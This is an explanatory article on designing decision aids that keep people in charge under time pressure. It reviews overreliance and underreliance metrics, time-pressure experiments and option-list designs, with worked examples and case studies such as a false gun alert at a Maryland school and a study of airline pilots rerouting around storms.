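# Decision aids that keep people in charge under time pressure

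## Decision aids, overreliance and how it is measured

A decision aid is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Examples include cockpit collision warnings and programs that read brain scans in an emergency department or rank targets for a military commander. One reason to keep a person in the decision is to catch the software's mistakes, but people often accept wrong advice. Designers have tried several remedies: showing options instead of one answer, describing the situation without advising, displaying how uncertain the software is, asking for the person's own judgment first, requiring a confirmation, and letting control shift between person and machine. Most of these remedies require extra thought, and many users of decision aids have very little time for it.

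In October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a possible weapon at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw that there was no threat and canceled it. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that the principal did not know about the cancellation and that the police became involved. Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him, according to The Baltimore Banner. CNN reported that the police department described the call as "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon," which did not show that software had only flagged a possible weapon.

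Overreliance is following an aid when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Canceling an alert about a real gun, for example, would have been underreliance by security staff. Both terms describe what people do, regardless of why they do it. One possible cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. At Kenwood, the cause was a message that failed to arrive.

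### Stages and levels of automation

The usual way to describe how much a machine does comes from work on remote-controlled submarines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale from full human control to full computer control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept a ten-step version of the scale and added a second dimension, which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The Kenwood system gathered and interpreted video with almost no human help, but people chose the response and carried it out.

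The ten steps fit the choosing and acting stages best. The table gives them in paraphrase, with the designs that sit at each step.

| Level | What the computer does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the choice | Status display, which says what is happening and leaves the response to the person |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Several options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Several options |
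| 4 | Suggests one option | Command display, which says what to do |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Confirmation step |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Automatic action |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or only if the computer so decides (9) | Automatic action |
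| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Automatic action |

A status display can be at level 1 for choosing and still do nearly all of the interpreting, so calling it "low automation" is misleading. Adjustable autonomy lets the division of work change during the task, so it has no fixed row.

If a distracted person doesn't respond, the machine does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Which level is safer depends on whether a wrong action or a late one does more harm, and on how well the person can take over when a highly automated system fails.

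Two of the remedies barely affect where an aid falls on the scale, which sorts systems by who has authority over the outcome. An aid is at level 4 whether it states 80% confidence in its suggestion or gives no confidence figure. A decide-first design, in which the person records a judgment before seeing the advice, is also at level 4 because it changes only the order of events. Most research on overreliance is about how strongly the advice sways the person with authority, which the scale doesn't measure.

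### When a person is in charge

A person is in charge of a decision if they can notice that the aid is wrong and have both the authority and the time to change the outcome. Formal authority alone is too easy to grant to be a sufficient test. The time available, called the decision window, runs from learning of a problem to the last moment at which a choice still helps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how safeguards on AI could fail, gives almost the same conditions for safety that depends on human intervention.

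Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more philosophical account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only with causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A mere observer lacks causal power, as does a person with what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody takes into account. They hold that the first three conditions make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Time is not a separate condition on their list, which matters little for a committee reviewing university applications, but an emergency doctor can have the knowledge and the authority and still act too late.

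In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count available time among the organizational conditions for oversight. They also warn that a poor arrangement can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. There is some evidence that people notice when they lack those means. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings describe participants' perceptions, and a person can feel in control without having control.

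An organization can run the three-part test itself by planting wrong advice in a realistic exercise. It can count how often people spot the error, check whether each rejection changes the outcome, and time the whole sequence against the decision window. Kenwood would have done well on spotting the error. Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* gives a timeline from district records, with an alert at 7:04 p.m., a cancellation by 7:06, the principal's report at 7:17 and the arrival of the police at about 7:23. If those times are right, staff caught the error about 11 minutes before the principal's report. Knowledge, authority and time were all present, but no one person had all three.

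The test arguably demands too much, since nobody can check every output of a fast system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reasonably argues that control does not require manual approval of each action. Limits on what the machine may do, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide part of the control. But then the claim that people are in charge applies to the whole arrangement, and the person at the screen may not be in charge of any single decision.

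### Measuring reliance

The two basic measures are simple fractions:

- Overreliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice
- Underreliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Accuracy alone can hide both overreliance and underreliance. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. With only two possible answers, a person who rejects the aid's advice is right only when the advice is wrong. Two hypothetical designs illustrate the problem.

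| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 78 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 18 | 8 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 90% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 2.5% | 15% |

Under design A the person is close to a rubber stamp. Under design B the person catches most of the machine's errors and pays for it with 12 new errors of their own. The general relation, where *p* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, *U* is underreliance and *O* is overreliance, is

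accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

When *p* is 80%, one extra percentage point of underreliance cancels a four-point cut in overreliance. When *p* is 95%, it cancels a 19-point cut. So the better the aid, the harder it is for any design that makes people more skeptical to raise overall accuracy. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the aid's 20 errors include the few cases in which someone dies, design B may be much better.

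Many tasks call for a number instead of a yes or no, and there researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a dispatcher expects an ambulance to take 10 minutes, the software estimates 20, and the dispatcher settles on 16. The dispatcher moved 6 of the 10 minutes toward the software's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the person's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. The formula also doesn't take the correct answer into account, so a high weight is desirable only if the advice was good.

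### What the first answer adds

Calculating the weight of advice requires a record of the person's judgment before they saw the advice. Such a record can also change the conclusion drawn from the yes-or-no example. Suppose the person, working alone, would have been right in 58 of the 80 cases in which the aid is right and 12 of the 20 in which it is wrong, or 70 of the 100 cases overall. The person and the aid then disagree in 34 cases, of which the aid is right in 22 and the person in 12. The totals in the first table are consistent with the following pattern.

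| Within the 34 disagreements | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches from wrong to right (of 22) | 20 | 10 |
| Person switches from right to wrong (of 12) | 10 | 0 |
| Person follows the aid (of 34) | 30 (88%) | 10 (29%) |

Under design B, the aid misled nobody. In all eight cases of "overreliance", the person had already made the same mistake unaided. The problem was that the person ignored 12 useful corrections.

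Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the standard definition on similar grounds. They cite experiments in which people with an aid did better than people alone but worse than the aid alone. That pattern suggests that people followed the aid too little, yet under the standard measure most of the loss counted as accepting bad advice. They instead take only the cases where the person and the aid disagree, and compare how often the person follows the aid with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information. If the details of each case were enough to reveal who was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the aid in 22 of the 34 disagreements (65%) and get 92 of the 100 cases right. By this measure, design A produces overreliance and design B underreliance.

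The method also separates the causes of the shortfall, which is 12 cases for both designs. Someone who followed the aid in 30 disagreements, as under design A, but chose the best 30, would score 84. Design A therefore lost eight cases because people followed the aid too often and four because they followed it at the wrong times, while all 12 of design B's lost cases came from following it too seldom. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate the aid is could correct a mistaken general belief about it, while poor case-by-case judgment may call for better information or a design that forces people to think. The method's weakness is that it relies on the score of an ideal decision-maker, which a researcher can calculate in an experiment with known answers but can hardly know in a real emergency.

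Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and found 22 studies that used objective data to measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten used the standard definition, ten used a newer one based on changes from the person's first answer, and two used a third based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. These definitions can give the same behavior conflicting labels. For example, a person who starts out wrong and switches to correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" under the standard definition but "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

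The formulas for measuring reliance also vary, and a reported overreliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. The review's appendix divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which would put overreliance at 29% for design A and zero for design B, compared with 90% and 40% in the first table. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, so the dispatcher's 0.6 would become 1.67.

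Some of the gaps that Raees and Papangelis found are directly relevant to work under time pressure. Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so a design could look successful while any underreliance it caused went unmeasured. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on lay people or crowd workers, and the tasks included classifying birds and judging hotel reviews. In 20 studies, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, which allows clean measurement but is itself a decide-first design. Much of what researchers know about overreliance therefore comes from people who had already formed a view, which a hurried user may never do.

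### Attention and trust

Overreliance comes partly from trusting an aid too much, but Raees and Papangelis note that people may also rely on a system they distrust because they have to, and that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether reliance is appropriate. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gave attention a central role. Checking an aid means looking at the raw data behind it, which competes with the person's other tasks, and people tend to move their attention away from the task a machine is already handling. They may then make an error of omission, missing a problem because the aid raised no alarm, or an error of commission, following a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found such errors among experts as well as novices, and found that training and instructions did not reliably prevent them. Some people even looked at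 the data that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. If this account is right, telling a dispatcher that the software errs in one case out of five may correct the dispatcher's trust, but it does not reduce the number of other calls competing for the dispatcher's attention.

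## How time pressure changes the use of advice

A dispatcher with other calls waiting is usually short of both time and attention. People are under time pressure when they have, or believe they have, less time than a careful decision needs. This can lead them to look at less of the evidence, stay too close to the aid's answer, or skip a check because the delay would do too much harm. Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision, so hurried people who accept more advice aren't necessarily using the aid badly.

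### How hurry affects a judgment

People short of time usually try to work faster. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, list two other ways of coping from earlier research: filtering, or concentrating on the information that seems most important, and omission, or ignoring some information altogether. They add that people under pressure tend to stick to one way of solving a problem even when it is a poor one. For someone using a decision aid, the raw data behind the advice are an obvious thing to ignore.

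What a person sees first also matters. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on a theory that people anchor because they stop adjusting too early. A person starts from the machine's answer, moves away from it while considering the evidence, and stops at the first answer that seems plausible. Each adjustment takes time and effort, so a hurried person stops closer to the machine's answer.

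Their model fits both effects into one equation. For a yes-or-no question,

final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

The evidence ratio is how much more likely the evidence would be if the correct answer were yes than if it were no, and the advice ratio is the same comparison for the machine's answer. All three exponents are 1 for a person who weighs everything correctly, and β is above 1 for a person who anchors on the advice.

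Suppose an aid that is right 85% of the time answers yes, and the person had no prior leaning. The advice favors yes by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, but the details of the case favor no by 8 to 1, so a person who weighs both correctly rejects the advice. If hurry halves the exponent on the evidence (α = 0.5), the evidence favors no by only 2.8 to 1 and the person follows the aid. The person also follows it if the evidence keeps its full weight but the exponent on the advice (β) rises to 1.5, because the advice then favors yes by 13.5 to 1. The mistake looks the same in both cases, but a clearer display of the evidence would probably help more with the neglected evidence than with the anchoring. These numbers are illustrative, because Rastogi and colleagues did not estimate the exponents for people in a hurry.

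### When to accept advice unchecked

Hurry also raises the price of checking. A check pays when

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) × (loss avoided) > cost of the delay.

Suppose software recommends a hospital for each ambulance patient and is wrong 10% of the time, and going to the wrong hospital lowers the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The table shows the calculation for two patients, whose numbers are also invented.

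| | Slow emergency | Fast emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the check | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Chance the check finds an error | 60% | 30% |
| Expected gain from checking | 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 points | 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6 points |
| Survival lost per minute of delay | 0.1 points | 5 points |
| Cost of the delay | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Better choice | Check | Accept |
| Error rate at which checking breaks even | 1.7% | 42% |

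In the fast emergency, a paramedic who checks none of the recommendations loses fewer patients than one who checks them all, but has an overreliance rate of 100%, the worst possible score on the standard measure.

The 10% is an average, but the paramedic may know something about this particular case. If the paramedic has just heard on the radio that the recommended hospital is turning ambulances away, the chance that the advice is wrong might be 50%. The expected gain from checking is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3 points, and even the fast check is worth doing. A sensible policy for fast emergencies is therefore to accept the advice by default and check it when something looks wrong. This works only if people still notice the warning signs, and they may miss them when they are filtering and omitting information.

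The formula leaves out the harm that checks can do. If the slow check also leads the paramedic to overturn 5% of the right recommendations, at the same loss of 20 points each, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 points, and the net gain falls from 1.2 points to 0.3. The harm from delay also seldom grows steadily. There may be almost none until the decision window closes, and then everything is lost. Workload matters too, because a dispatcher who spends two minutes checking one call keeps the other callers waiting. When many calls are waiting, even an emergency that would otherwise leave time for a check may need a quick decision.

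Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people make a rough version of this calculation, often subconsciously, and count mental effort as a major drawback. They tested the idea on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time named an exit, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the answer was wrong, the route ran through a wall. In the first of five experiments, with 340 participants, people who saw only the answer overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted route made no notable difference in easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the hardest, where solving the maze alone took a lot of work and spotting a crossed wall was fairly easy. In later experiments, overreliance also fell when the explanation was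 easier to check and when a correct answer paid more.

These experiments varied effort and reward, so applying them to time pressure requires a further inference. A deadline makes each second spent checking matter more, so people would probably check less unless the check is very quick. The ambulance example counts what the patient loses, but the person deciding feels their own effort. A tired dispatcher may therefore skip a check that was well worth making for the patient.

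### Deadlines, timers, workload and stakes

"Time pressure" in this research can mean a real deadline, an on-screen timer, or a heavy workload. With a real deadline, a late decision is useless or harmful. A timer can make people hurry even if little happens when it runs out. A heavy workload leaves too little time for each task, though no single task has a deadline. High stakes differ from all three because they make mistakes more serious and may well slow people down. Emergencies tend to combine all of these, as do many experiments, so it is hard to tell which one caused the result.

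Stress may harm decisions most when it coincides with time pressure, as researchers found in an experiment they describe in Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* On problems where a target value could be reached within a weight limit, decision quality dropped from 83% to 57%. However, the researchers had not planned to combine stress and time pressure, and were still trying to replicate the result.

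*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested the effects of a timer and financial stakes separately. The study asked 302 crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task that unaided people get right only 55% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then could change their own. The bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents in every condition. In one condition a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and in another participants earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

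The threat of losing money made people slower. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with little change in overall accuracy. The timer made people faster and generally worse at using the advice. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a timer, and hurried more than the limit required. Their belief that time was short seems to have caused much of the decline in how well they used the advice.

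There is some evidence here that pressure can improve the use of advice, but it comes from the threat of losing money, not from the timer. Among people who saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, this threat made them more likely to correct a wrong first answer and no more likely to abandon a right one. Even so, they corrected wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation. Among people who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, the threat made them less likely to correct a wrong first answer and more likely to abandon a right one.

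Greater reliance on the AI can't fully explain the timer's effect. Haduong and Smith think the timer led people to rely on the AI, and one participant's account of the timed reviews fits: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But the timer also made people who saw either kind of explanation less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and simple deference would have made that switch more common. Some people probably deferred to the advice, while others may have stuck with their first answer because reconsidering took time.

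Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, studied something closer to an ordinary working deadline. They gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Their measure of reliance compares the number of steps a developer took, *n*, with an estimate of the steps an average person would have needed without AI, *m*:

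offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Developers with a one-hour limit handed over about 45% of the work to the AI on average, compared with 31% for those with a four-hour limit (reliance scores of 0.451 and 0.308). The hurried developers also reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less. Yet the two groups rated their mental load almost equally (3.63 and 3.56), which suggests that people can rely on a tool more without feeling much more strained. The score doesn't account for whether the AI's work was wrong, so it measures reliance in general, not overreliance. The result is also weaker as independent evidence because the researchers expected time pressure to raise reliance and used the comparison partly to test the score itself.

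Boussemart and colleagues, from M. L. Cummings's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran an experiment that combined workload with a deadline. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match cruise missiles to missions. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. Participants could ask the software for a complete plan, which always obeyed the fixed rules but usually wasn't the best one available. The odds of using the software more often were twice as high under pressure, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. Overall performance did not differ significantly. Perhaps the pressure was too mild to affect performance, or the software made up for it.

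Some participants relied on the software too little. Several said afterward that they should have used it once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had decided early on that learning how it worked wasn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same kind of reasoning, but here it led to underreliance. The best score in the high-pressure version went to a participant who let the software produce a plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. One person's result proves little, but it illustrates accepting a plan by default and checking the parts that matter most.

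### Time before the advice and time after it

Extra time may have a different effect before the advice than after it. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw the student's details and the AI's prediction together, for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on early. The researchers planted wrong predictions in cases that participants should have been able to get right. People rejected 48% of these predictions at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds.

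In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated gain from the extra 15 seconds is about 15 points, with a plausible range from under 2 to 27. That is a large improvement for so little time, but the estimate is rough because each participant saw only two planted errors at each time limit.

Their follow-up, with 479 participants, was less encouraging. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Average accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the group that worked without AI. In cases where the AI had low confidence and was wrong, people without AI had 25 seconds and got 61.8% right. People who had the same 25 seconds but also saw the AI's wrong answer got 37.5% right, compared with 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. So the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 24 points, and the extra time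 alone recovered only about one of them. Adding a label that said the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy from 37.5% to 43.8%.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had before and after the advice. More time after the advice made people more likely to follow it, which looks like the opposite of the first result from Rastogi and colleagues. The effect of time before the advice depended on the task, and participants generally stuck to their initial responses.

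Anchoring could explain both findings. Extra time lets people move away from the answer they started with, which means away from the machine's answer if they saw it first and toward it if they formed their own first. Following advice more often may also be an improvement if the advice is right. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, read earlier research as showing that enough time after the advice reduces blind acceptance of it, but people could still accept more advice overall. Forming a first answer also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people under time pressure decided faster when the advice came before their own answer.

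A slower machine can accidentally give people time to make their own assessment. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people watch a simulated drone flight in virtual reality, in poor light. Participants had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or a non-target. One AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time. The other was right 90% of the time but took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to answer, during which participants could look for themselves.

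| | Instant AI | Delayed AI |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Implied overall accuracy | 79% | 87% |

The last row combines the others and assumes that the reported rates hold across all trials. About half of the eight-point gap in that row arises because the delayed AI was right more often. The rest reflects how well people did with each kind of advice, and here the delay may have helped. But the AI's speed and reliability changed together, so the experiment can't show how much was due to timing. The paper also describes the workload as constant in one place and as alternating between low and high in another. People with the delayed AI did slightly worse overall than the AI alone would have done, which weakens the case for using a delay to keep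 the person useful.

Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by combining the participants' separate answers. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the instant AI and 100% with the delayed one. Adding people helps much less when they have all copied the same mistake than when they make different ones. The participants never worked together, so the simulation leaves out discussion, rank and other features of real teams. But it suggests that a second reviewer who sees the same instant advice may be a weaker safeguard than one who looks at the problem before seeing the advice.

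### Experts with ten seconds

Most of these participants were students or crowdworkers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on screen. Half of the estimates in each round had a 10-second countdown.

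The mean weight of advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. An earlier paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports almost identical figures of 0.49 and 0.55. The two papers also report the same number of estimates and the same average confidence, so they appear to describe one experiment and shouldn't count as two confirmations.

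Relying more on the AI did not make the hurried experts less accurate than they would have been without it. The table shows how far, on average, their estimates were from the true percentage.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Expert with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

On average, hurried experts with AI were slightly closer to the truth than unhurried experts without it. This is the best evidence in these studies that relying more on an aid can be a reasonable response to time pressure.

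Rosbach and colleagues looked for automation bias, defined as cases where an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of a clinically important threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), equally often with and without the countdown. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4, although there were only 19 in each condition. The researchers concluded that automation bias was not the main bias, since the experts seemed reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own.

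The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, and it would be higher as a share of wrong advice. A correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one in only 29 cases. By that count, the AI did more harm than good at the threshold, even though it brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

The two-week gap complicates the main result as well. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

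|final answer − first answer| / (|final answer − advice| + |final answer − first answer|).

An expert who ignored the AI would still give somewhat different answers two weeks apart, and this formula would count the difference as reliance. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which could produce some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54. A regression gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, but more variable first answers could inflate that increase too. The finding is plausible but would be more convincing if a control group had repeated the task without AI.

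Other research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which people relied on it less when time was critical. They suggest that the effect depends on the task. The accept-or-check calculation would also predict this, because people have little reason to skip a check that takes only a glance, even under a deadline.

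### From timers to real danger

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a staged emergency, the closest this literature comes to a real one. After a robot guided participants to a meeting room, artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot then directed people to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in by. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

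This is a striking amount of trust in a machine that people had good reason to doubt, and they could easily have considered the alternative, since everyone knew where the entrance was. But every participant faced the alarm, so there is no comparison group to show what people would have done without it. They may have assumed that a robot with an emergency role had better information about the building than they did.

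Crowdworkers with timers differ from professionals in danger in several ways, and these differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. A crowdworker who checks too little loses 50 cents, while a doctor or pilot has much stronger reasons to check. Professionals also know more, which helps them catch mistakes, whereas crowdworkers who can barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling advice. Among the pathology experts, the weight of advice was about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). For these reasons, the crowdworker experiments probably exaggerate overreliance.

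Experiments in which the AI is often wrong may make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. The AI was wrong on half of the hotel reviews and on about 42% of the students in the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. Aids used in practice are usually much more accurate, and someone who has seen an aid succeed hundreds of times has less reason to watch for the next failure. Time pressure at work also has a different source. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because of the number of cases waiting, and a 10-second countdown may not reproduce how they behave under that pressure.

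Training protects some parts of performance better than others. Hou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. The paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. The emergency medical workers Hou and colleagues interviewed spoke of "falling to the level of training." A paramedic who has rehearsed the treatment but never rehearsed disagreeing with the software's advice may therefore handle the patient well and still miss a mistake in that advice.

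## Showing several options instead of one recommendation

The main hope behind showing several options is that a paramedic who has never practiced rejecting the software's advice may still be able to choose between two hospitals on a screen. People can approve a single recommendation without comparing it to anything, but choosing between two requires at least a glance at how they differ. The list may also contain the right answer when the software's top recommendation is wrong. But reading a list takes time, and experiments suggest that it protects people from the software's mistakes less than one might expect, especially if the software lists its top recommendation first.

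### How an aid produces options

Most of these aids generate candidates, remove the ones that break a rule, rank the rest and show how they differ. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe a prototype of the same name that they built for military analysts, which performs the first two steps. The analyst enters assumptions about the enemy's mission, units and habits, such as whether the enemy would leave a defending unit alone in a valley. Weasel then lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits the assumptions. In one example, there were six. Hayes and colleagues deliberately left the analyst to decide which arrangements deserve attention.

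Skywise sells software for airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The company says the software computes several complete flight plans, uses color to show which ones comply with the rules, and lets the dispatcher sort them by measures such as fuel burn and total distance (Skywise, 2026).

Sorting looks neutral, but it can settle much of the decision. Suppose an aid finds four ways around a storm.

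| Route | Extra time | Extra fuel | Closest distance to the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, close | 0 minutes | 0% | 10 miles |
| North, wide | 4 minutes | 2% | 40 miles |
| South | 8 minutes | 3% | 50 miles |
| South, late turn | 11 minutes | 4% | 50 miles |

The software can safely drop the late southern turn, since the other southern route is at least as good on every measure. It can't eliminate any of the remaining three this way. The close northern route, for example, ranks first on fuel but last on distance from the storm. A combined score needs a weight for each measure, and whoever sets the weights decides how many minutes each extra mile from the storm is worth. Showing the table leaves that judgment to the pilot, who can see that four more minutes adds 30 miles of distance from the storm.

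Rankings can also produce lists with little real choice. If the software ranks hundreds of routes by fuel use, the top three may all be versions of the close northern route that differ by a few miles.

Designs vary in how much of the choice they leave open. A full list shows every option the software found but takes the longest to read. A ranked top three is faster to read but may omit the best option. A second opinion shows another adviser's answer next to the first. In a joint design, the person proposes an option and the software works out the consequences, or the person sets limits and the software searches within them.

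Whether a top three beats a single recommendation depends partly on how well people choose from it:

chance of a right choice = (chance the right option is on the list) × (chance the person picks it if it is there).

Suppose the software's top recommendation is right 80% of the time and its top three options include the right one 95% of the time. To do as well as someone who always accepts the top recommendation, a person choosing from the three must pick the right option in at least 84% of the cases where it appears (0.80 / 0.95). An unhurried expert may manage that easily, but someone with five seconds to read three options may not, and would then do better with the single recommendation. Prediction sets, lists built to contain the right answer a stated share of the time, raise the chance that the right option is on the list but not the person's chance of picking it.

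### Thirty pilots and a storm

The classic experiment on this subject is about flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, reroute aircraft around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of the same tool, with ten pilots per version:

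- **Sketching:** The pilot clicked out a route point by point on a weather map, and the software calculated fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes.
- **Constraints:** The pilot could also set a maximum level of turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic:** The software also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

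Every pilot could build and compare alternative routes. The tool showed up to four at once, with the time, fuel and distance for each.

In the hardest of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio ran into scattered thunderstorms. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. With its default limits, the software proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. A western route was better because summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown together. The software did not account for this risk because it treated the forecast as certain.

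| Pilots in the storm case (of 10) | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one kind of detour in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Nine of the ten pilots in the second row worked out alternatives, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they accepted the automatic suggestion without looking at anything else. Several started from the suggested eastern route and then generated the western one. They checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. Seeing no other plausible route, they went back to the eastern one. They showed no sign of asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong, so they tested the alternative more strictly than the computer's suggestion. At least one of these pilots said afterward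 that he would have preferred the western route.

An easier case helps explain why sketching protected people. Pilots who sketched a route around the north of a storm had to choose each leg, and at one point had to zoom in on a map that showed the shortest path running close to the storm. Seeing this led several of them to wonder whether the storm might move. Six of the ten sketchers took a wider route. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 took the computer's route, often after viewing it only on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable, but the sketchers had considered a risk that most of the others had not.

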